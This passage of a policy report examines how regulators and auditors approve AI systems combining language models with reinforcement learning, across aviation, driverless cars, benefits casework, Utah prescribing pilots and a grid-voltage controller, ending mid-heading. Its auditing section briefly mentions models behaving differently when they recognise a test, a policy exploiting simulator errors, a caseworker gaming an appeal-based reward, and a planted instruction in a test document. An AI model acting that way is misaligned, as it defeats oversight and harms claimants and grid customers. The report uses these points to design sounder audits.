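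In March 2024, EASA issued non-binding guidance on machine learning as Issue 02 of its concept paper. The guidance covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, which excludes systems that keep learning in service. Aviation engineers grade software by the harm its failure could do. EASA will initially not accept aircraft software trained by supervised learning in the two highest grades, and it will accept software trained by unsupervised learning only in a low grade. EASA set these limits because experience is lacking and it does not yet have accepted ways to show that such software meets some of the agency's hardest objectives.

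In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03, which adds RL and Level 3 systems, and took comments until 12 August. A developer can train an RL policy in simulation and freeze it before approval, so including RL does not mean letting a system learn by trial and error on live traffic. EASA's announcement does not lift the restriction on learning in service, so applicants would be wise to assume it still applies.

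EASA expects much more evidence than an average success rate. An applicant must describe who will use the system and for what, and define the conditions in which it is meant to work. The applicant must then show that the training and test data cover those conditions and that the model performs adequately on new data. If Malik's grid controller had needed such approval, its developer would have had to state whether the intended conditions included the loss of a transmission line. The policy failed rapidly in that case, which would have been a reason to refuse approval or limit its use. EASA (2026) also advises authorities to ask whether people can realistically perform their assigned role in abnormal conditions, because placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

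Explanations are also part of the evidence, and EASA wants them tailored to the reader. A controller handling two converging aircraft needs a brief explanation at the right moment, while an accident investigator needs detailed records of how the model reached its output. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) addresses the controller's need by adding an explanation layer to an RL program that supports decisions about en-route aircraft.

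The main distinction in the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is between "learned" AI, which stays fixed while it operates, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. A reinforcement learning policy trained in simulation and then fixed would be learned AI. The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for such systems, although it needs new methods for showing compliance. It treats learning AI as a research topic, because nobody can check every version of a constantly changing program, and suggests that such systems might need new regulations, such as repeated certification.

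Under the FAA's approach, a developer may use records from operation to train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance before use. An aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again to add AI. If a combined system relies on a supplier's model that changes every few months, the developer would have to keep the old model available or repeat the safety work each time the supplier changes it.

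The FAA's distinction is harder to apply to systems with memory. A language model's parameters may be fixed while the system around it stores notes on past flights and adds them to the prompt. The system's behaviour could then change from week to week without new training. Such a system is probably not static in its operating environment, as the roadmap defines it. To call it "learned", an applicant would need to freeze the memory too, as Yang and colleagues did in their voltage study.

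Traceability is the harder technical problem. Aviation engineers normally divide a requirement for the aircraft into requirements for each system, then each component, and check each level against the one above. The FAA acknowledges that this method fails for machine learning, because nobody can trace thousands of numerical weights back to a written requirement. It proposes heavy stress testing of the component, followed by more tests in the complete system and aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such software with confidence.

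Aircraft collision avoidance is an encouraging example of regulators accepting an optimised policy. The older system, TCAS, used rules that engineers designed around particular scenarios. The standards for its successor, ACAS X, replaced those rules with risk models that the FAA says came from machine learning. Developers calculated the advice in advance by a method closely related to RL, which scores each possible manoeuvre by its expected consequences. The result is a fixed table that engineers can search for bad advice. Engineers cannot search a large neural network as thoroughly, so ACAS X does not show that regulators should accept every policy trained by reward.

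The FAA's roadmap covers aircraft and related systems in flight. It leaves out the use of AI to make airspace more efficient, so it does not govern the air-traffic software that the agency is introducing around Washington. The FAA runs air-traffic control as well as regulating aviation, so it operates that software itself, and the office that oversees the safety of its air-traffic service is also inside the agency. For aircraft, the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers' own staff, a practice that was heavily criticized after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

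### Driverless vehicles

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to self-driving vehicles, whatever software they use. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene. The government must write safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or while looking at their phones.

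| Permission | Who holds it | What the government examines | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle authorisation | Authorised self-driving entity | The vehicle's driving; the company's repute, finances and competence | Named self-driving features, in stated places and conditions |
| Operator licence | Operator of journeys with no user in charge | The company's ability to oversee vehicles and deal with problems | Running vehicles with nobody on board responsible for driving |
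| Passenger permit | Company offering the service | The proposed service, including access for disabled people | A taxi-like or bus-like service in a stated area, for up to five years |

The Act's most useful idea is the authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives for as long as the authorisation lasts. If the vehicle misreads a temporary sign and enters a closed road, the fault may lie in a language model from one supplier or an RL policy from another, but the government can deal directly with the authorised entity. That company can settle the matter with its suppliers afterwards. In the feeder case, by contrast, the grid company, the provider and the maker of the upstream model might continue to dispute who is responsible.

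A "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is positioned to take over driving, is generally not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. They must still respond to a valid request from the vehicle to take control, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If there is no user-in-charge, the licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act also creates inspectors to investigate incidents and find ways to reduce risk, without assigning blame.

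Most of this system is not yet running. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024 and left much of the detail to later regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would bring forward the passenger permits to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026. It planned to complete the full system in the second half of 2027. A passenger permit replaces taxi, private-hire or bus licensing but does not certify the driving software, so the pilots give the public less protection than full authorisation is meant to provide.

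The regulations will have to settle which software updates need fresh approval. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. If an authorisation is limited to city streets, an extension to motorways would plainly go beyond it. A retrained model that drives on the same streets is a harder case. Requiring a full new application for every version would delay safety fixes, but if companies decided which updates mattered, they could replace most of the approved driving software a little at a time. The railway rule on accumulated changes would be a good template.

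Road mileage alone also cannot show that a new version is safe enough. Great Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. By the same calculation as for the railway, a vehicle would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. No company can repeat that for each update, so an authority will need to rely on simulation, difficult test scenarios and records of less serious crashes, and to check how well each of these predicts rare fatal crashes.

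In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the vehicles before sale. The standards cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights, but do not include a driving test for software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate a defect and order a recall, but only after the vehicle is on the road. It can also exempt a limited number of vehicles from a standard, which matters for designs with no steering wheel.

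US states decide who may operate a driverless vehicle on their roads, and their rules vary widely. California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers. A company needs the department's approval to extend its service to new areas or kinds of road, but a new software version within the existing limits does not normally require another permit. Texas had no such permit for years, then passed a law in 2025 requiring state authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles.

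A state permit can be useful mainly because the state can suspend or revoke it, even if the company's vehicles meet every federal equipment standard. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had already been hit by another vehicle. The department also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

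Some driving software now combines a language model with reinforcement learning (RL). Alpamayo-R1, which Nvidia described in October 2025, is a single model that takes in camera images, writes short reasoning about the scene and plans the vehicle's path. Nvidia trained it first on examples and then by RL, with rewards for sound reasoning and for a path that matches it. Nvidia reported that RL improved the match between reasoning and action by 37 per cent, and that the model responded in 99 milliseconds in a test vehicle, in which time a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres.

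Better agreement between a model's reasoning and its actions would help an approving authority, but it does not prove that the stated reason caused the action. Examiners could test a car's explanation in the same way as a grid controller's. For example, if the model's stated reason for slowing is a cyclist, they could remove the cyclist from a simulated scene and see whether the car still slows.

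## Who approves AI decisions in public services

Whoever approves AI to decide benefits claims has to look at how the system reaches its answers as well as how often they are right. A benefits agency needs a legal power to make the decision, must apply the right test to the facts, and usually owes the claimant reasons and a fair chance to respond. If it refuses a claim for the wrong reason, a court can set the refusal aside, sometimes even when the claimant was not entitled to the money.

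A safety filter helps less here than on the feeder. It can check that a claimant has reached pension age or that a payment is below the legal maximum, but it can't use a fixed limit to decide whether a back injury makes someone unfit for work. Average accuracy is also less reassuring, because a system that decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 98 per cent right still makes 2,000 wrong decisions, and each claimant affected can demand a correct one. The errors may also share a cause, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where an unlawful way of estimating income produced invalid debts for hundreds of thousands of people.

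### Caseworkers trained by reward, and policies that choose whom to inspect

One possible combined system is a language-model caseworker, trained with RL on earlier cases, that reads an application for disability benefit and the medical letters, then drafts a decision with reasons. The choice of reward would matter at least as much as it does for voltage. A reward for matching past decisions would teach the model past officials' mistakes. Many people never appeal, so a model rewarded for decisions that survive appeal could earn the reward by refusing those least likely to appeal.

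Government staff already use language models to search guidance, summarise files and draft letters. Most commercial models go through some reinforcement learning before an agency buys them, so these assistants are combined systems, but only in a weak sense, because their developers rewarded them for helpful answers rather than lawful decisions on claims. There is no well-documented case of a government letting a language model trained for casework with reinforcement learning decide benefit claims on its own.

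In the summer of 2020, Greece used Eva, an RL system without a language model, to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Its designers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have. A hypothetical system combining RL with a language model might use the language model to read complaints about care homes and an RL policy to choose which homes to inspect.

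Such a policy learns only about the people it selects. Eva's designers therefore reserved some tests for groups they knew little about. In a benefit-fraud unit, the same technique would mean investigating some claimants mainly to improve the data. This may be statistically sound, but an official would need a lawful reason for each investigation.

### Canada's impact score

Canada's federal government ties the seniority of the person who approves a system to the system's risk score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, so a department cannot avoid it by arguing that a system is not AI.

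The department answers a questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, and its 41 questions about precautions carry up to 77. The score is:

score = R / 169, or 0.85 × R / 169 if M is at least 80 per cent of 77

R is the total for risk and M the total for precautions, so a department needs 62 points for precautions to earn the 15 per cent discount. The 2023 text of the directive attached these requirements to each level:

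| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | May be automatic | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | May be automatic | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the most senior civil servant in the department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. At the two lower levels, an assistant deputy minister still answers for compliance, but the directive does not require anyone to approve the system's launch.

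The discount can remove safeguards by lowering a system's risk level. Suppose the disability caseworker scores 95 points for risk, which is 56 per cent, or Level III. The discount lowers this to 48 per cent, or Level II, and the department no longer needs the deputy head's approval or a person to make the final decision. Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but some of the points are for consultation and privacy measures, which do little to prevent a mistaken refusal. It would be safer if the discount reduced paperwork but did not remove the requirement for a human decision.

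Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about precautions, but for questions about risk it makes the system look safer when the department knows less. Questions about data carry 55 of the 169 risk points, and a department that builds on an upstream model may know little about the data behind it.

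Expert reviewers are the main protection against a score that makes a system look better than it is. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to check the questionnaire against the evidence first. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should wait until the department has dealt with it before continuing. Reviewers should have at least five years' relevant experience and access to the model where possible. But the department chooses them, may pay them, and may publish a summary instead of the full review. It can also reject their recommendations if it explains why, so reviewers cannot withhold approval from a bad system, though they can embarrass the department into fixing it.

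The directive also requires departments to obtain and keep every released version of any proprietary software in the system, and to retain the right to test it. Departments can do this with a program installed on government computers, but a department that rents a language model over the internet would struggle to comply, because suppliers rarely hand over the model itself.

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the aims as more transparency, stronger senior accountability and better testing, and reports that the questionnaire now covers systems and their effects in more detail. Under current guidance, departments should also approve their published assessments when they update them. Because the amendments dealt with senior accountability, a department should check the approval levels in the current appendix before relying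 on the 2023 ones.

Canada separately publishes a register of the AI systems its federal government uses. It began with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, ranging from early research to full use (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Departments can switch a system on without having its entry accepted. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) criticises the register for presenting AI as "reliable tooling" instead of as decisions that people can contest. The criticism is fair for refused claimants, because knowing that a system exists does not help them much unless they also know what it did in their case. The government consulted the public on improving the register between January and March 2026.

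### The US memorandum and its waivers

In the United States, each federal agency approves its own AI under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Unlike Canada's directive, the memorandum is specifically about AI. According to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*, its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. The firm ML Strategies lists access to housing, education, credit and government programmes among the subjects covered. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects.

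The American wording, "principal basis", leaves more room for argument than Canada's "assists or replaces". Suppose a language model summarises a claimant's medical file and an official decides from the summary. Canada's directive would cover the tool if it supports the decision. An American agency could argue that the official's judgement, not the summary, was the principal basis. Yet if the summary omits a diagnosis, that omission may determine what the official decides.

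The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive requirements when meeting them would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. According to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, the agency must make waivers public and safely stop using any noncompliant AI that has no waiver. Publication is a useful check because outsiders can question weak justifications. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", and an advocate is a poor choice to decide alone when safeguards can be dropped. Requiring a second signature, perhaps from the agency's civil-rights or legal office, would improve the process with little extra work.

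Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards for high-impact AI in place. In December 2025, OMB added rules on truthfulness and political neutrality for buying language models, but agencies kept the power to approve high-impact uses. The memorandum does not cover state agencies, which run unemployment insurance and much of the country's health and food assistance. A state benefits office using the language-model caseworker would answer mainly to state law, federal programme rules and constitutional requirements of fair procedure.

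### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act classifies AI used for benefits casework as high-risk more clearly than AI that controls a feeder. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The provider still carries out its own conformity assessment, but several safeguards that the Act waives for infrastructure apply to benefits. The agency must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, notify a market surveillance authority of the result, and register its use of the system in the EU database. It does not need the authority's permission, or a reply, before using the system.

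These duties start in December 2027. Data-protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and an agency will often need specific legislation before it can automate refusals. The restriction may still apply when a human signs the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same issue would arise if a benefits official almost always followed the model's recommendation.

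A policy that chooses which claimants to investigate is harder to classify. It does not decide eligibility, but the agency may reclaim money based on what the investigation finds. The Act's preamble says that AI intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law-enforcement AI. A learned policy that selects taxpayers for inspection could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if it repeatedly singled out the same kind of small business.

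The United Kingdom has concentrated on disclosure. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. They must publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record describes the tool's purpose, how it works and what staff do with its output. Publishing the record does not authorise the tool's use. A department's senior officials normally make that decision, subject to the department's legal powers, and large projects also need central approval for the spending.

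Departments were slow to comply at first. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that they had published only 33 records by January 2025, although the number has grown since. Calculating a compliance rate would require a full list of the tools in use. A missing record may mean that a department has no such tool or that it has not disclosed it, and a claimant cannot easily find out which.

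### Staged permission in Utah

Utah is testing a more gradual form of approval in a pilot with Nolla Health, which lets AI prescribe acne treatments with less physician review as evidence accumulates. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and physicians review its decisions daily. After that, they check a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

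The system chooses from preapproved treatments using facial photographs and structured medical information. Whether it combines a language model with RL is unconfirmed, but regulators could apply the same stages to a system that does.

The state's own account of the stages is somewhat different. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives performance conditions as well as a sequence:

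| Stage | As ASCO AI in Oncology reported it | As the state describes it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves every prescription | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Second | Daily review afterwards | Weekly review afterwards, if agreement reaches 95% with no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases |
| Third | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly audit of at least 10% |

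A hard stop is a fixed rule that blocks the AI or sends the case to a person, for example when a patient is pregnant or under 18. The difference between the two accounts affects safety, because a bad prescription could go unreviewed for a day under one and a week under the other. The protocol in the signed agreement is the text to check because it binds the company.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can approve a pilot only if the head of the agency that regulates the relevant occupation also signs. The resulting agreement relaxes particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that it is not an endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI, and it leaves federal law in force. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks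 whether the company's product is a medical device that needed clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Utah has no power to waive that federal requirement.

Physicians objected to how the state approved an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had not consulted it and argued that every refill requires clinical judgement. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state kept the pilot going but now takes new proposals to a working group of the board, which gives physicians an earlier say but no veto.

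### What the stages can miss

Staged permission is good at finding common errors before they cause harm. If the AI chose an unsuitable cream for one patient in ten, physicians would almost certainly notice within the first 100 patients and could correct each prescription before anyone used it.

Rare errors are harder to detect. If one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the chance of seeing no such error in 100 patients, with one prescription each, is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. In 500 patients it is still 61 per cent. If a trial of 500 patients finds no serious errors, the calculation used earlier for railways gives 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ 500, or six in 1,000. If the service later treated 50,000 people, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 300 serious errors.

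Checking only a sample of prescriptions makes errors slower to find. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions, physicians must check about 3,000. If they check a tenth of the total, the AI will have issued 30,000 prescriptions by then, about 30 of them seriously wrong. These figures assume that physicians recognise every error they check. A reviewer who sees the same photographs and answers as the AI will not discover a pregnancy that the patient did not mention. Reports from patients may reveal such cases sooner, and under Utah's rules a severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

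Agreement with physicians is a weak measure of safety by itself. A system can pass with 95 per cent agreement whether the remaining cases concern the strength of a cream or a dangerous allergy. Physicians also disagree with one another. According to State of Utah slides on the Doctronic pilot, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves, which is encouraging but does not show who was right. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the early sample was small and that the company's own physicians reviewed the cases. The state has since begun an independent review.

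The rule against missed hard stops is better because it focuses on dangerous cases, but its value depends on how many such cases the AI has handled. If only four pregnant patients applied and the system blocked all four, it could still miss about half of such patients. A system with a 53 per cent miss rate would block all four about one time in 20. Testers can gather more evidence without putting anyone at risk by submitting hundreds of made-up cases involving pregnant patients. Utah says outside auditors stress-test the guardrails, and they should do so before the AI starts prescribing alone.

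Utah has fixed a related weakness in the Doctronic pilot. At first, the company could move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, so most of the evidence for a rarely prescribed drug might have come from a common one. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions. Another pilot, with Legion Health, uses larger samples and stricter thresholds for some psychiatric medicines. Clinicians must agree with the AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases, then 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Even a perfect record across all 1,250 cases would only show that the serious-error rate is below about 2.4 in 1,000.

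It is reasonable to accept that uncertainty with acne creams, because most mistakes are mild and patients can stop using the product. A benefits agency could use the same method by having officials decide every claim first and then compare their decisions with the AI's. It would need to move through the stages more slowly, because a wrongly refused claimant may immediately lose the money to pay rent, and the agency may not learn of its mistake until an appeal succeeds months later.

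## How an auditor tests a combined system

It is hard to tell from a single voltage command whether it was right, because that depends on the sunshine, the load, the morning's instructions and the state of the other equipment. An auditor of the feeder therefore has to test the controller in many conditions, then check that the grid company uses it only in those conditions. No law prescribes a standard audit for combined systems, but engineers already have suitable methods from other control software. The figures for the feeder are again illustrative.

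### The safety case

An auditor needs a precise claim to test. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, the operator often sets one out in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides its main claim into smaller ones that people can check. For the feeder, the main claim might be that the controller, with the present wiring and equipment, will cause a voltage outside the legal limits no more than once per million decisions.

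| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The language model records instructions correctly | Test documents with known answers | Real notes are messier than the test documents |
| The RL policy proposes suitable actions | Simulated days | The simulator leaves out some real conditions |
| The safety filter blocks dangerous commands | Deliberately bad commands | The filter's map of the feeder is out of date |
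| Relays disconnect inverters if the filter fails | Physical tests | The relays use the same meters as the filter |
| Staff can return to conventional control | Timed drills | Night staff have never practised |

The auditor should spend the most time on the right-hand column, because the company has little reason to look for flaws in its own argument.

A well-organized safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a long service record meant the aircraft was safe. A grid company could easily make the same assumption about a controller that has run without incident for a year.

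The auditor should also judge the evidence separately from the conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this when it reviewed the AI company Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Similarly, an auditor who thought the feeder's controller was probably safe would still have to report the missing tests.

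### Permitted conditions and the definition of failure

The audit begins with the conditions in which the grid company may use the controller. Engineers should write them precisely enough for software to check every five minutes, such as "at least 18 of 20 meters reporting and solar output below 4 megawatts" rather than "normal weather". The conditions should also cover the feeder's wiring, the kinds of instruction the language model may receive and the equipment that may be out of service. If any condition is not met, conventional inverter settings should take over, and the auditor should test that handover too.

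The auditor and the company must also agree on what counts as a failure before they run any tests. If only an illegal voltage counts, a policy that proposes a dangerous command every hour will have a perfect record as long as the filter catches every one, so the auditor should count the filter's corrections separately. They need to decide how long a voltage must stay outside the limits to count as a failure, and whether ten customers with illegal voltages at the same moment count as one failure or ten. A provider that settled these questions after seeing the results could choose the answers that made its product look best.

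### Testing each part

To test the language model, engineers write sets of morning documents with known correct answers. Some should include difficult cases, such as two conflicting maintenance notes about the capacitor bank, or a note with a planted instruction to ignore the hospital's ceiling. The auditor runs each set several times, because the model's answers may vary, and counts wrong ceilings separately from harmless differences in wording.

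The test documents should look like real ones, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing only a finished model. Apollo Research also points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. On the feeder, the auditor would need to know who can edit the prompt and whether anyone else checks the change.

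To test the RL policy, the auditor can change one meter reading at a time and look for small changes that cause large jumps in the action. The auditor can also keep one meter's reading stuck at 1.00 while the other readings rise.

The auditor should test the safety filter by sending it thousands of deliberately bad commands, including some in situations where no available command would keep every voltage within legal limits. Ordinary operation is a poor test because a good policy rarely outputs a dangerous command.

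### How many clean decisions are enough

Suppose the controller makes n decisions without a failure, and each decision has the same independent chance p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. The earlier figures for railways, road deaths and prescriptions come from the same rule.

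To show that the feeder's controller fails less than once per million decisions, the auditor needs about three million decisions with no failures. At 288 decisions a day, that would take about 28.5 years. If one failure occurred, the auditor would need about 4.7 million decisions with no other failure, which would take the company roughly 45 years of operation.

A target of one failure per million decisions is not especially strict. It allows about one failure every nine and a half years on a single feeder, but about 105 a year for a company with 1,000 feeders.

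A hundred feeders running the same controller could collect three million decisions in 104 days. But the calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, and these would not be. One bank of cloud can cross all hundred feeders in an afternoon, and the same policy will tend to make the same mistake on each. Even on one feeder, a decision at 13:05 closely resembles the one at 13:00. A more cautious auditor might treat each day as a single trial. After a full year without a failure, that auditor could conclude only that failures occur on fewer than about 0.8 per cent of days, or about three days a year.

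The auditor also needs the results of every test run, including those that the provider abandoned. A controller that fails on average once per million decisions has about a 5 per cent chance of completing a run of three million without a failure. If the provider tries 20 such runs, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 64 per cent. A report containing only that run would be accurate but misleading.

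### Testing the whole system in simulation

Parts that pass their tests separately can still work badly together, as they did in the switching study. The auditor should therefore simulate complete days, from the forecast and maintenance notes to the voltages at customers' homes.

Simulation lets an auditor run large numbers of tests quickly. If each simulated decision takes a hundredth of a second, three million take a little over eight hours. The auditor can also include storms and equipment faults that might not occur on the real feeder for decades.

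A simulated test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the conditions the simulator includes. Suppose one real decision in 10,000 occurs in conditions it leaves out, such as two meters failing during a storm, and the controller fails in a tenth of those cases. Those failures alone would put its real failure rate at one in 100,000, ten times the target, and simulating more days would never reveal them.

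The auditor can check the simulator by giving it the weather, loads and equipment settings from past days and comparing its voltages with the meter readings. If the simulator is often wrong by 0.004, a simulated voltage of 1.048 does not show that the real voltage would have stayed below 1.05. It is also better to use a different simulator from the one the policy trained in, because the policy may have learned to exploit that simulator's errors. Some public bodies have suitable facilities. The New York Power Authority, a state-owned utility, has expanded a laboratory that uses digital twins to test how new technologies affect the grid, according to RTO Insider's *New York Department of Public Service (NY DPS)*.

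Most randomly chosen days are easy, so the auditor should also search for days on which the controller fails, for example by repeatedly adjusting the weather and loads to make the voltages worse. This finds weaknesses quickly, but it does not give a failure rate because the auditor has chosen the days for their difficulty.

### Running beside the engineers

The auditor next runs the controller on live readings, still disconnected from the inverters, and compares its proposals with what the engineers and the existing equipment do. Live data contain problems that a simulator's designers may not have imagined, such as late readings, mislabeled meters or maintenance notes full of local abbreviations. Engineers make mistakes, so someone has to examine each serious disagreement before counting it against the controller.

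The main weakness of this test is that the controller's commands never affect the readings it receives. If it proposes 40 kilovars and the existing controls use 60, the next voltage reading results from the 60. Small errors that together would have pushed the voltage steadily upwards may therefore look harmless one at a time. The auditor can estimate their combined effect in the simulator, but the result then depends on the simulator again.

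A 90-day trial includes 25,920 five-minute decisions but only 90 morning records. Even if the language model makes no mistakes in those records, the upper bound on its error rate is about 3.3 per cent, or one morning a month. A set of 3,000 test documents with no errors would lower the bound to one in 1,000, at least for documents like those in the set. An auditor also learns little about midday voltages in June from a 90-day trial in winter.

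### Inspecting the records of live use

Once the controller is in service, the auditor needs the full record of each decision and the version of every component. The auditor can then run the stored policy on the stored readings and check that it makes the same proposal. If a policy that makes no random choices makes a different proposal, either the records are incomplete or someone changed the software.

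A program can search every reading for illegal voltages, but people have to review instructions, overrides and staff responses. They should look at the worst days as well as a random sample, because a random sample of 30 days has only a 26 per cent chance of including a problem that affects one day in 100.

The auditor should also obtain readings from meters that the controller does not use, preferably at customers' premises. If the controller's meter reads 0.02 too low, the controller's records could show a year of legal voltages while customers received voltages outside the legal limits.

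All this evidence applies to one version of the system. Suppose the provider retrains the policy after two million clean decisions. The auditor can replay the old readings through both policies, but even if the policies agree 99.9 per cent of the time, they differ on 2,000 decisions. In service, a different command would also change the next voltage, so the new policy would soon face situations that the old records do not contain. The auditor has to repeat the simulated days, concentrating on rare conditions, which the old records barely cover. Tests of unchanged parts, such as the relays, remain useful. A new upstream model, a new prompt or a rewired feeder also weakens the earlier evidence.

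### Which auditors can demand answers

Few auditors could carry out every step, because the people with the best access often work for the company, and outsiders with legal powers may lack the expertise to run the tests.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Usually everything except the upstream model | Weak | Depends on management |
| Body accredited under EU law | Documents and test data; sometimes the trained model | Legally separate, but the provider pays | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
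| Sector regulator | Whatever its governing law allows it to demand | Separate from the company | Can often order records and changes |
| State audit office | Records of public bodies | Separate from ministers | Can demand records and publish findings, but rarely order changes |

An internal team can begin work before the design is fixed, when changes are easy to make. It is more independent if it reports to the board rather than to the manager who wants to launch the controller.

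Where the EU AI Act requires an outside assessment body, that body may examine the provider's training and test data. It can demand access to the trained model only if other reasonable checks prove insufficient. Providers of infrastructure systems do their own assessments, so an outside body would normally examine the feeder's controller only if the provider chose to hire one.

Outside certification has also failed to catch deliberate fraud. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, its EU assessment body, certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that, under the rules of the time, such bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the devices. An auditor of the feeder should have the right to choose test days and collect meter data without warning.

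### New York's audit of utilities

New York's Public Service Commission began its audit of AI in gas, water and electric utilities with an order on 17 September 2026. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the order required "a complete inventory" within 60 days, so the first filings were due on 16 November. The commission will compare the utilities' procedures with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". Its concerns include hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

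The order defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. The feeder's language model and RL policy would both qualify. Utilities must report twice a year and state what type of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). A combined system doesn't fit neatly into either type. If a utility listed the language model and the RL controller as separate tools, the commission might not notice that one sets goals for the other.

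So far the audit covers only paperwork. A utility could describe an excellent testing procedure without showing the commission any test results, and the order sets no acceptable failure rate.

The commission could go further under Section 66 of the state's Public Service Law (reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Service Law Section 66*), which lets it order improvements to gas and electric companies' equipment. It can also select an independent auditor for a management audit and make the company pay. Such audits usually concern planning and efficiency, but the same arrangement would suit an audit of an AI controller because the company pays the auditor but doesn't choose it.

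### What Dutch auditors found

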